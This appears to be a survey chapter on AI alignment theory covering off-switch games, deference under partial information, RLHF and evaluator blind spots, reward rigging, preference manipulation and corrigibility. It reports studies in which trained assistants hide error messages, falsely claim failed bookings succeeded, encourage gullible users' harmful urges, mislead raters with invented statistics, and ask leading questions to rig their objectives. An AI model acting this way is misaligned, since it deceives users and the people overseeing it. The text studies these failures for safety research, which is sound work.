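Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim in the exchange, that any learning rule people now know how to state would lead to an objective whose pursuit destroys everything they value. He did not prove this there, and it is hard to believe that it holds for every rule. Almost everything people say and do is evidence that they do not want to be killed, so a rule would have to be badly wrong to miss that. Subtler mistakes are easier to imagine, and his argument about shutdown needs only a mistake that people would want to correct. Alexander thinks the disagreement comes down to whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of people that they cannot correct.

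Russell compared a learning rule to a method for finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Writing down the method and proving it correct is real progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of what people want. But nobody has yet proved such a rule correct, and even a correct rule would make correcting the AI unnecessary without making the AI allow it. If the programmers left out a line of the rule, the AI would have no reason to let them add it later.

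## When the human knows less than the AI

When Alice approved the hotel with the drilling, she reasoned well but lacked a fact that Rob had. The off-switch theorem for a perfectly rational human does not cover such cases, because it assumes the human knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption.

### A game in which each player sees part of the picture

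The *partially observable off-switch game* keeps the moves and the shared payoff of the original game but changes what the players know. The state of the world is first drawn at random from a prior that both players know. The human and the AI then each observe something about the state, possibly different things. The payoff depends on the state and whether the action happens.

The state includes whatever the human wants, so the original game is the special case in which she sees everything that the AI sees.

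A *policy* is a rule that gives a player's move for every observation the player might make. An *optimal policy pair* is a policy for the human and one for the AI that together have the highest expected payoff of any pair. If the AI bypasses the human under an optimal pair, the cause cannot be a wrong objective or poor reasoning on her part, since neither can occur in the model.

### The file-deletion example

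A user wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant obtains code for the job from another program. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which kind it has. Running the code is worth:

| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
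|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, while legacy code on a version 2.0 computer just fails to delete the files. Not running the code is worth 0.

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked, so she goes by the average payoff for her version. That average is −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she approves. The code runs in two of the four equally likely cases, and the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

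Now suppose the assistant asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking. The user answers as before. The code runs in three cases, and the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well, so an AI with the right objective will sometimes act without consulting a perfectly rational human.

The assistant has a good reason not to ask about legacy code, because the user would be wrong every time. She would refuse the code on version 1.0, where it works, and approve it on version 2.0, where it fails. She makes no mistake in her reasoning, and repeating the question would not make her wrong less often. Her answers about modern code are always right, however, and an assistant that never asked about anything could expect only 1/2.

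Bypassing the user changes the outcome in only one of the four cases, the one in which she would have refused legacy code that works. By the payoffs in the table, this leaves her no worse off. Garber and colleagues reply that such payoffs may not capture everything a person cares about. For example, the table doesn't include whether the user minds a program running code on her computer without permission. If she does, the pair of policies that is optimal under these payoffs may not be the best for her.

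### Who should decide

Two results cover the extreme cases. Suppose the AI's observations add nothing to the human's, meaning that somebody who knew what the human had seen would learn nothing more about the state from what the AI had seen. Then there is an optimal policy pair in which the AI always defers. If instead the human's observations add nothing to the AI's, there is an optimal pair in which the AI never defers. In both cases, the better-informed player can make every decision because the other player has no additional information about the state.

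Neither player has to know the whole state. If neither Rob nor Alice has heard about the builders, Rob can always defer to Alice about the hotel with the drilling, because he knows no more about it than she does. But an assistant that sees everything its user sees and has learned what she wants never needs to ask her.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Garber and colleagues show with counterexamples that the AI does not always defer more often as the human learns more, or as the AI learns less.

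### Informing the human can make the AI ask less

In a variant of the file-deletion game, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code. The payoffs for running the code are:

| User's version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user knows only the first digit of her version number. If it is a 1, running the code is worth −3/4 on average, so she refuses. If it is a 2, she approves. The assistant does best to ask her about both types of code, which gives an expected payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

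Now suppose she looks up the full version number. She still refuses version 1.0 but approves version 1.1, where the average is +1/2. If the assistant still asked about everything, the expected payoff would rise to 7/6. But it can get 4/3 by asking only about type B and running type A without asking.

She has learned more about her computer but nothing more about the code. This improves her answers about type B and makes her answers about type A worse. When she knew only the first digit, she correctly refused type A on version 1.1. Now she wrongly approves it on that version, and she still wrongly refuses it on version 1.0.

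Keeping information from the AI can backfire in a similar way. In another example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code but sometimes introduces new ones. The programmer knows whether she is a novice, who always benefits from the help, or an expert, who benefits only when there are many bugs. An assistant that can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs asks her when there are few or some, and fixes them without asking when there are many. If it cannot tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few. It then asks less often and does worse, with an expected payoff of 5/3 instead of 11/6.

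Giving either player more information never lowers the payoff when the two play optimally together. But it can make the AI more or less willing to defer, depending on which combinations of cases the two players can now tell apart.

### Messages between the human and the AI

When the assistant asks only about modern code, the user can infer from being asked that the code is modern. Deferring therefore works as a signal, which is one reason an AI may defer in some cases and not others. If the AI and the user could talk beforehand, the AI might not need to use its questions as signals.

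This works if the AI can describe everything it has seen. In the first file-deletion game, the assistant only needs to tell the user whether the code is legacy or modern. She then approves exactly when the code matches her version, and the expected payoff rises to 2. The user could instead tell the assistant her version. The assistant would then never need to ask, and the payoff would again be 2. Full communication in either direction gives the best result, and whoever receives the information makes the decision.

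A limited channel can make the AI defer less than no channel at all. The table below adapts an example by Garber and colleagues. The human sees the situation, the AI sees the plan, and all twelve combinations are equally likely. (With the original payoffs, an AI that always asks does equally well, so one number here is slightly higher.)

| Situation | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −20 | −2 |
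| 2 | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| 4 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

Without messages, the AI's best policy is to ask about every plan. The human approves only in situation 4, and the expected payoff is 60/12 = 5. If the AI can send one of two messages, its best policy is to carry out plan 3 without asking and use the messages to tell her whether the plan is 1 or 2, which are dangerous to confuse. The expected payoff is then 79/12, or about 6.6. If it asked about all three plans, two of them would have to share a message, and the expected payoff would be at most 78/12. With three messages, it can identify every plan, and its best policy is again to ask about all of them.

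If plans 1 and 2 are rare but have proportionally larger payoffs, one more message can take the AI from always asking to almost never asking.

Receiving fewer messages from the human can also make the AI ask less often. In the example for this result, an AI that gets no hint from the human switches itself off in four out of five cases, because acting could lead to a loss of 30. It asks less often than it would with a hint, but it is also more cautious.

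### A human who misses what the question tells her

In an optimal pair, the human must know the AI's policy well enough to draw the right conclusion from being asked. Garber and colleagues prove that finding an optimal pair is computationally hard in general. They also cite experiments in which people who cannot coordinate beforehand think only one or two steps ahead about what other players will do. They therefore study a human who decides from her own observation and ignores what the AI's question reveals.

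This makes no difference in the first file-deletion game, because her answers stay the same. In other games, giving such a person better information can leave her worse off. Suppose an action is either type A or type B, only the AI can see which, and there are three equally likely situations. In situation 1, both types are worth +1. In situation 2, type A is worth +2 and type B is worth −3. In situation 3, both types are worth −4.

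If the human can recognize only situation 3, she approves in the other two, where the average is +1/4. The AI then asks about type A and switches itself off for type B, which gives an expected payoff of (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. If she can tell all three situations apart, she refuses in situation 2, where the average is −1/2. She does so even if the AI asks only about type A, because she ignores what its question implies, and the expected payoff falls to 1/3. If she understood the question, she would approve and the expected payoff would stay at 1/2. An AI serving a human who ignores what its questions imply can therefore gain by keeping her less informed.

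Even a user who has all the facts can give the wrong answer by accident. Suppose the assistant in the first game tells the user which code it has, but she gives the opposite of the right answer with probability ε. For legacy code, the expected gain from the good case is 1.5 and the expected loss from the bad case is 0.5. The error-rate limit for the one-step game is then 0.5/2, so the assistant asks about legacy code only if ε is at most 25%. For modern code, the gain and the loss are both 2.5, so the limit is 50%. Telling the user which code it is reduces her error rate on legacy code from 100% to ε, but the assistant still asks her only if ε is within the limit.

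### What the game leaves out

The analysis assumes that everyone is perfectly rational, except for the human who ignores what a question reveals. It also assumes that asking a question doesn't reduce the payoff and that the game lasts one round. Relaxing these assumptions would often make the AI defer less. If each question reduced the payoff by more than 2.5, the assistant would stop asking even about modern code. If the game were repeated on the same computer, the user's first answer about modern code would reveal her version. The assistant would then know everything she knew and would never need to ask her again.

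Garber and colleagues built their examples to show what can happen, and they do not know whether similar cases arise often in the real world. The file-deletion game seems ordinary, since a user and an assistant often each know things about the user's computer that the other doesn't. Nayebi later proved guarantees for this game when the AI ranks deference above its task.

### How hiding a fault can raise the score

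A fact the human doesn't know spoils one decision in the off-switch game, but in RLHF what raters cannot see affects everything the assistant learns to do, because their ratings become the objective. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator who sees only part of what the assistant did, forms a belief about the rest, and compares replies by the value she expects under that belief. She is otherwise noisily rational. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it trains the assistant to maximize how good its work looks to her.

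One example is an assistant that installs software while an evaluator reads the log. The assistant can add a short command that discards error messages. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the installation succeeds 60% of the time. A success is worth 10, a failure with an error message is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −10 because nobody knows to repair it. Skipping the installation is worth 0. Skipping and hiding a failure both leave the log blank. When the evaluator sees a blank log, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and 90% that it skipped the installation. She therefore rates a blank log at 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 0 = −1.

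| What the assistant does | Average true value | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 | 4 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 |

Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, although this halves the true value of its work. Hiding an error raises the score whenever the evaluator rates a blank log above an error message, which in this example means whenever she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below 50%. Lang and colleagues trained assistants in a simulation of their own version of this example, and the assistants switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the theory predicted.

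More ratings would not help, because the analysis already assumes an unlimited number. But if the evaluator knew that the assistant always hides errors and never skips the installation, she could conclude that every blank log meant a failure. She would then rate blank logs at −10, and the score for hiding errors would fall to its true value of 2. Lang and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when the evaluator knows the assistant's policy and reasons perfectly about it, but they consider such an evaluator unrealistic.

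An evaluator can also be too suspicious. In Lang and colleagues' second example, a successful installation leaves no entry in the log by default, and the evaluator prefers short logs. If she takes the missing entry to mean that the assistant skipped the installation, training favours a long log that she doesn't want to read. They call this *overjustification*, in which the assistant makes the evaluator underestimate it less but achieves less true value. They call the first problem *deceptive inflation*, in which the assistant gets a higher score while the evaluator overestimates it more. Both definitions compare the assistant with one that does what is truly best. If what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and training favours a policy that is not truly best over one that is, the favoured policy must show at least one of the two problems.

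### When the true objective can be recovered

Designers could try to correct for what the evaluator cannot see. Lang and colleagues prove that, if two conditions hold, designers who do this can use unlimited comparisons from her to work out the true value of every course of events, up to a constant that affects no decision. The designers must know what she believes when she sees each possible observation, and any two objectives that differ by more than a constant must lead her to give different ratings.

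The installation example meets the first condition if the designers know about the 10%, but it can fail the second. Her rating of −1 for a blank log reveals only that

0.1 × (value of a hidden failure) + 0.9 × (value of skipping) = −1

The true values, −10 for a hidden failure and 0 for a skipped installation, satisfy this equation, but so do +8 and −2. An assistant that settled on the second pair would hide errors even though it understood her beliefs perfectly. If the designers also showed her runs in which she knew the assistant had skipped the installation, she would rate those runs at 0, and the equation would then give −10 for a hidden failure.

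Designers can't know a person's beliefs exactly, but if the second condition holds, small errors about her beliefs lead to only small errors in the objective. If they assume 12% instead of 10%, the inferred value of a hidden failure is about −8.3, and the assistant still shows its errors. But if they assume more than 20%, the inferred value is higher than −5, and the assistant goes back to hiding its errors.

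In four simulated tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. In the fourth, that version still hid errors because several objectives fitted the ratings. Theory predicted the same ambiguity in one of the three successful tests, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck. The evaluator was also simulated, so the tests do not show that anyone could measure a real person's beliefs well enough.

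### Seeing everything and still misjudging it

Showing people more does not always tell them what they need to know. A mathematician may have a whole proof in front of her and not notice that it is wrong. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the earlier model to cover such misjudgements as well as missing observations. It describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it had grasped the ball and rewarded the wrong behaviour.

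In this model, a person values an AI's behavior by its features. She multiplies the weight she gives each feature by how strongly it is present, then adds up the results. Her rating uses the strengths she believes are present, which may differ from the real ones. A learner that knows both the real strengths and the ones she believes can attribute her approval to what she thought she saw. If she praises the robot hand because she believes it has the ball, when it is only hovering in front of it, the learner concludes that she values grasping, and it does not reward hovering.

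Suppose the mathematician gives a weight of 8 to correctness and 2 to clarity. If she takes every clear proof to be correct and every unclear one to be wrong, the learner can infer from her ratings only that the two weights add up to 10, and cannot tell whether she wants correct proofs or clear ones. But she can check short proofs reliably. If she rates a clear, correct one at 10 and a clear, wrong one at 2, the learner can work out both weights. When she later rates a long, clear proof at 9.2 because she is 90% sure that it is correct, a learner that knows it is wrong can value it at 2.

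Lang and Forré prove the general version. The weights need not be unique, but the value of everything the AI might do is certain if every possible combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations the person believes she has seen. This gives designers a reason to include cases that people can judge well. The result also requires the learner to know which features are present, including whether the long proof is correct, and what the person believes about each case.

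To relax the second requirement, they show that a model with different features can replace the exact one. It must be able to represent every objective and every pattern of ratings that the exact model allows, and it must leave no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, since researchers can already translate some of these representations into concepts that people understand. This proposal is preliminary and untested. Their evaluator can be wrong about what happened but always weighs her beliefs consistently, so their analysis does not cover a person who is both misinformed and careless.

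## When the AI can influence the answers it receives

If an AI's success depends on the objective it learns from people's answers, it may do better by steering those answers towards an objective that is easy to satisfy than by finding out what people want.

### A leading question

Suppose Alice cares about either price or quiet when she travels, and Rob thinks the two are equally likely. The city is full of bargains but has few quiet rooms. If she cares about price, Rob can find her a hotel worth 10 to her, but if she cares about quiet, the best he can find is worth 4. A hotel of the wrong kind is worth 0.

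Rob can ask a neutral question, "Does price or quiet matter more to you?", which she always answers correctly. Or it can ask a leading question, "I've found a great bargain. Shall I book it before it goes?" She says yes if she cares more about price, but she also says yes 80% of the time if she cares more about quiet.

If Rob's designers define her objective as whatever her answer implies, the neutral question gives Rob an expected score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. The leading question makes her sound like a bargain hunter 90% of the time, so its expected score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. Rob therefore asks the leading question, even though Rob learns less from the answer.

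If Rob instead values the booking by what she wanted before it asked, it chooses the neutral question. The leading question gets her a hotel worth 10 if she cares about price. If she cares about quiet, she says no only 20% of the time, and only then does she get a good hotel, worth 4. The leading question's expected value is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 4 = 5.4, which is lower than the neutral question's.

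| Rob's question | Score by what her answer implies | Score by what she wanted before |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7 | 7 |
| Leading | 9.4 | 5.4 |

The second Rob treats her answer as evidence. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" to the leading question raises the probability that she cares about price from 50% to only 56%, and a "no" lowers it to zero. Since she says yes 90% of the time, the average probability after asking is 0.9 × 56%, which is still 50%. An AI that updates correctly can't expect to shift its belief in a chosen direction by choosing what to ask. The first Rob expects its belief to rise from 50% to 90% just by asking the leading question, so it can steer what it comes to believe through its choice of question.

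This protection depends on Rob knowing that the question is leading. If Rob's designers assumed that Alice answers every question correctly, Rob would expect 7 from both questions and might pick the leading one because it saves time. If an AI is trained by trial and error and its reward depends on Alice's answers, training will favour the wording that scores 9.4, even if the AI has no model of her psychology and nobody intended this result.

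### Learning that the AI cannot rig

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give formal conditions for a learning process that is safe from this kind of steering. A *learning process* in their sense is any rule that assigns a probability to each objective once the AI has acted and seen the results. They define two properties:

- The process is *unriggable* if nothing the AI does changes the objective it can expect to learn, averaged over everything that might happen.
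- It is *uninfluenceable* if the objective depends only on facts about the environment that the AI can discover but not change.

The second condition has a simple formula. Write R for an objective, μ for a possible environment and h for the history of what the AI did and saw. There must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that, for every history,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over all environments. The AI's actions can affect its belief about which environment it is in, but they have no other route to the objective. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

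Their main example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and will become a banker or a doctor depending on the answer. Being a banker is worth 10 and being a doctor is worth 1, each by its own standard. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either of them reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

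Now suppose each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other parent. The chance of hearing "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But the child can still influence the career, because whenever the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides it.

In another example, a coin flip decides which colour an AI will play in a game of chess, and the AI's objective is for that colour to win. Before the flip, the AI can swap the objectives, so that it earns its reward if its opponent wins. With or without the swap, the objective has a 50% chance of being a white victory, so the process is unriggable. The AI still swaps the objectives, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

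A riggable process can even lead an AI to make a choice that is certain to be worse under every objective it might learn. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both objectives, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point for being a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an AI with an unriggable process never makes such a choice. For any riggable process, some reassignment of the objectives would lead the AI to make one.

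They also propose a way to make any process uninfluenceable. Suppose an AI must pursue whatever objective somebody writes on a note and puts in an envelope an hour from now. The AI could write the note itself. But if its instructions refer to the objective the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the AI on, it gains nothing by tampering with the note.

The researchers tested this idea with simulated agents in a small grid, where money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and every step cost 0.1. The ordinary agent adopted the advice of whichever parent it reached first. The *counterfactual* agent pursued what the mother would say if asked, and the researchers judged both agents by that standard:

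| What the agents believe about the parents | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

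In the second row, the ordinary agent can predict the answer and avoids asking, because without an answer its official objective still gives half its weight to being a banker. It calculates its reward for this as 4.9. An assistant with this flaw would consult people least when it expected an unfavorable answer.

The counterfactual agent does well partly because the researchers chose the mother's advice as the correct standard. Designers of a real system would have to choose a standard and define it precisely, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to avoid rigging must settle a great deal in advance.

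The basic assistance game satisfies the stronger condition because the objective is fixed before the AI acts, and the AI only gathers evidence about it. But this holds only relative to the AI's own beliefs. If Rob has a wrong model of how Alice responds to questions, the way it words a question can still lead it to the wrong conclusion about the objective, even though it expects to gain nothing by choosing that wording.

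### Which version of a person counts

The leading question changed what Alice said. If it had also made her want a bargain, she would have enjoyed the hotel, and it would be unclear whether Rob had served her well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose objectives change over time, partly because of what an AI does.

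In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob does not want to see them at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later exposure at +100. If the AI scores each moment by what Bob wants at that moment, and the interaction lasts at least three rounds, its highest-scoring plan is to convert him.

Scoring everything by Bob's original wishes would prevent this if he started out as a sceptic. But if he already believed the theories when the AI learned his objective, it would keep showing them to him, and if he lost interest on his own, it would revive his interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*.

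An AI that judges outcomes by a person's original wishes can even have a reason to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI could motivate him, but he would hate living as a poet. An AI that scored his life by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

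Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation should count:

| Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards the AI for making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| The person at the start | Locks in wishes she might have outgrown, and can still reward influence |
| The person she would have become without the AI | Rules out help in improving on that, and can still reward influence |
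| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves her development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Makes the AI less capable, and can still reward influence |
| One version that the designers consider right | They have to pick it, and the AI may still move her away from it |
| Every possible version, each of which must like the result at least as much as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

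Making the AI plan less far ahead helps prevent some kinds of influence but not others. An AI that looks only one step ahead has no reason to spend time changing a person's preferences, since the benefit comes later. But it will still serve clickbait, which people click on now and resent afterwards. An AI that plans further ahead would avoid clickbait because it would foresee the loss of trust.

Designers cannot determine from the numbers which version of a person the AI should serve. A child who hates the piano until she can play it fits the same pattern as Bob, and most people would approve of her teacher. Carroll and colleagues hope that AI can make acceptable trade-offs without a general theory, as people do when they help each other.

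Requiring an AI to accept correction also does not settle which instruction it should follow when a person's instructions conflict. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who, worried about her health, tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Whether the assistant obeys or refuses, it overrides one of her instructions.

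### An adviser who always asks

Armstrong (2018) argues in *The limits of corrigibility* that even an AI that leaves every decision to the person could determine the outcome. He imagines a valet whose elderly billionaire employer wants to look through the family albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews in his will. The employer doesn't have time to see every photo, so the valet can favour one grandnephew by putting the best pictures of him on top.

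Showing a representative selection would be fairer, but it is unclear what the selection should represent. The billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows he also likes flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. The billionaire may also be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, when he mistakenly remembers himself as better than he was. If he decides to leave the money to charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good, the valet can shape his values as well as his choice.

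Choosing the questions can be as powerful as choosing the photos. Suppose the billionaire judges Adam, Ben and Carl by three criteria, and of any two he prefers the one who ranks higher on at least two of them:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | Adam | Ben | Carl |
| Need | Ben | Carl | Adam |
| Loyalty | Carl | Adam | Ben |

He then prefers Adam to Ben, Ben to Carl, and Carl to Adam. If the valet first asks him to choose between Ben and Carl, and then between the winner and Adam, Adam inherits. Starting with Adam and Ben makes Carl the heir, and starting with Adam and Carl makes Ben the heir. The valet can therefore pick any heir he likes by choosing the order of the questions, even though he never lies and obeys every answer.

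Armstrong accepts that designers could teach an AI to avoid threats, tricks and slanted information, but argues that this would achieve little if the AI could talk anyone into anything in a pleasant hour's conversation. He concludes that designers have to judge influence by its outcome, comparing what the person ends up believing and valuing with what that person ideally should. An AI that could make this comparison would already know most of what people want, so its willingness to accept correction would add little. He still thinks weaker versions could be useful as "training wheels" while people work out what they value.

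Paul Christiano, whose account of corrigibility Armstrong was criticizing, replied that corrigibility depends on what the AI is trying to do. He would not want an AI to try to change his values without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation. If he asked such an AI what it was trying to achieve and it answered truthfully, he would object, and it would stop. To keep going, it would have to lie, and he could ask further questions to look for inconsistencies. An AI that passed this questioning would either be corrigible or have constructed an elaborate set of lies, and Christiano thinks the difference is clear enough to base a definition on.

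Armstrong answered that true statements can mislead too. The valet could truthfully say that he is trying to help his employer write the will as well as possible, if those were his instructions. Rohin Shah, another researcher, sided with Christiano on the importance of motive. Suppose the valet encourages the billionaire to judge charities by their administrative costs. Shah would object if the valet did this to make his own work easier, but not if he did it because he knew his employer was frugal.

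Wei Dai put a harder case to Christiano, in which the AI has no hidden motive. It honestly offers to explain the arguments about some moral question, but it overrates certain kinds of argument and presents them very clearly. The user questions it, finds nothing wrong and adopts a mistaken view. If the AI follows the user's current wishes, nothing corrects either of them, and small errors could accumulate. Christiano agreed that corrigibility does not solve this, but considered it a separate and less urgent problem. Dai's AI would pass Christiano's test, which is aimed at deliberate manipulation, and still do harm.

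### Hiding information for someone's benefit

A simpler safeguard would be to forbid an AI from hiding anything from people. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that even an AI with exactly the right objective would sometimes have a reason to break this rule. The paper defines an action as *interfering with observations* if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff but tell the person more.

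An AI may interfere with what a person sees in order to pass on what it knows. Suppose a user is looking at a list of ten versions of a program, and only her assistant knows which ones work with her other software. If it cannot talk to her, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. If she knows it does this, the shorter list is more informative than the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that an AI never needs to interfere in this way if it has no private information or can freely share everything it knows. The second condition may not hold in practice, because explanations take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

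An AI may also interfere to find out what someone wants. In another example, a user has to pick one of two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about the brand of processor. Both computers are built for ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only which brand she prefers. The assistant disguises one as a graphics machine, watches which she picks, and uses what it learns for later jobs. It would not need to do this if she could tell it her preference.

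Emmons and colleagues avoid calling any of this deception, because a person who knows the AI's policy can allow for it and still form accurate beliefs. But few users know their assistant's policy, and many would consider disguising the computer a lie.

Human error gives an AI a third reason to interfere. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual would tell her which setting is right and how much it is worth, while a short summary would tell her only which is right. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she does slightly better with the summary:

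- With the summary, she always compares an expected 4 with 0. She is right about 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average.
- With the manual, she is right 99.9% of the time when 7 is at stake but only 73% of the time when 1 is at stake, for an average of 3.86.

The gain is small, but an AI following the same logic can take a decision away from a person altogether. Emmons and colleagues simulated a shopper choosing among five products. She saw one half of each product's value, and the AI saw the other half for two of them. When she chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four of the products, so she made the final choice with only one left. The more reliable she was, the more useful information the AI destroyed by hiding products.

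An AI may therefore hide something from a person without working against them. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they withhold information and let users turn this off. These features would also help expose an AI that hides things to make its work look better, as the assistants that discarded error messages did.

### Models trained on approval

Two 2024 experiments showed how easily language models learn to exploit the people who rate them. Both used small open models much weaker than current ones.

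In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and failed, but the user could not see this. Users tended to react badly when told of an error, so after a few rounds of training the assistant claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

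In another setting, users described urges such as taking drugs and asked for support. The researchers made 2% of the users gullible and likely to reward encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The assistant learned to recognize the gullible users from their background descriptions and encouraged their urges, but still gave the others sound advice. A test on typical users would probably have missed this behavior. The assistant's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not change.

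The researchers then tried to prevent the damage. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about the ticket, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

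The assistant's written reasoning is relevant to Christiano's test. In it, the assistant almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even when the researchers made that justification as hard as possible. When the researchers confronted the assistant, it sometimes admitted to tailoring its answers and sometimes refused to continue. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's behaviour, so this does not show what the assistant was "trying" to do. But it suggests that an AI asked about its aims can give a reassuring answer without deliberately lying.

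The experiment cannot show how often real people would reward such behaviour, because the users were simulated and the researchers chose how they would react. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether the work came from a model before or after RLHF.

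The evaluators approved more of the work after training, although it was hardly ever more correct:

| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong work that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
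| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The reading model learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The programming model learned to write tangled code that passed the simple tests evaluators tend to use but failed harder ones. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness does not explain their mistakes. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models improved at their tasks and misled people far less.

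These results undermine the error-rate limit's assumption that a person's error rate stays the same while the AI learns. Training on approval raised the error rate, to above 50% in the first row, which is worse than a coin flip. Many of the new errors were wrong approvals, which give a confident AI little reason to stop asking for permission, so it could keep doing so while the people it asks get worse at refusing.

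### How persuasive AI is now

By 2026, leading models were better at persuading people in writing than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

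The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. After another eight hours of coaching with a tool based on the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and canvassers by about 7 pence.

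The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI as brief and as slow as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

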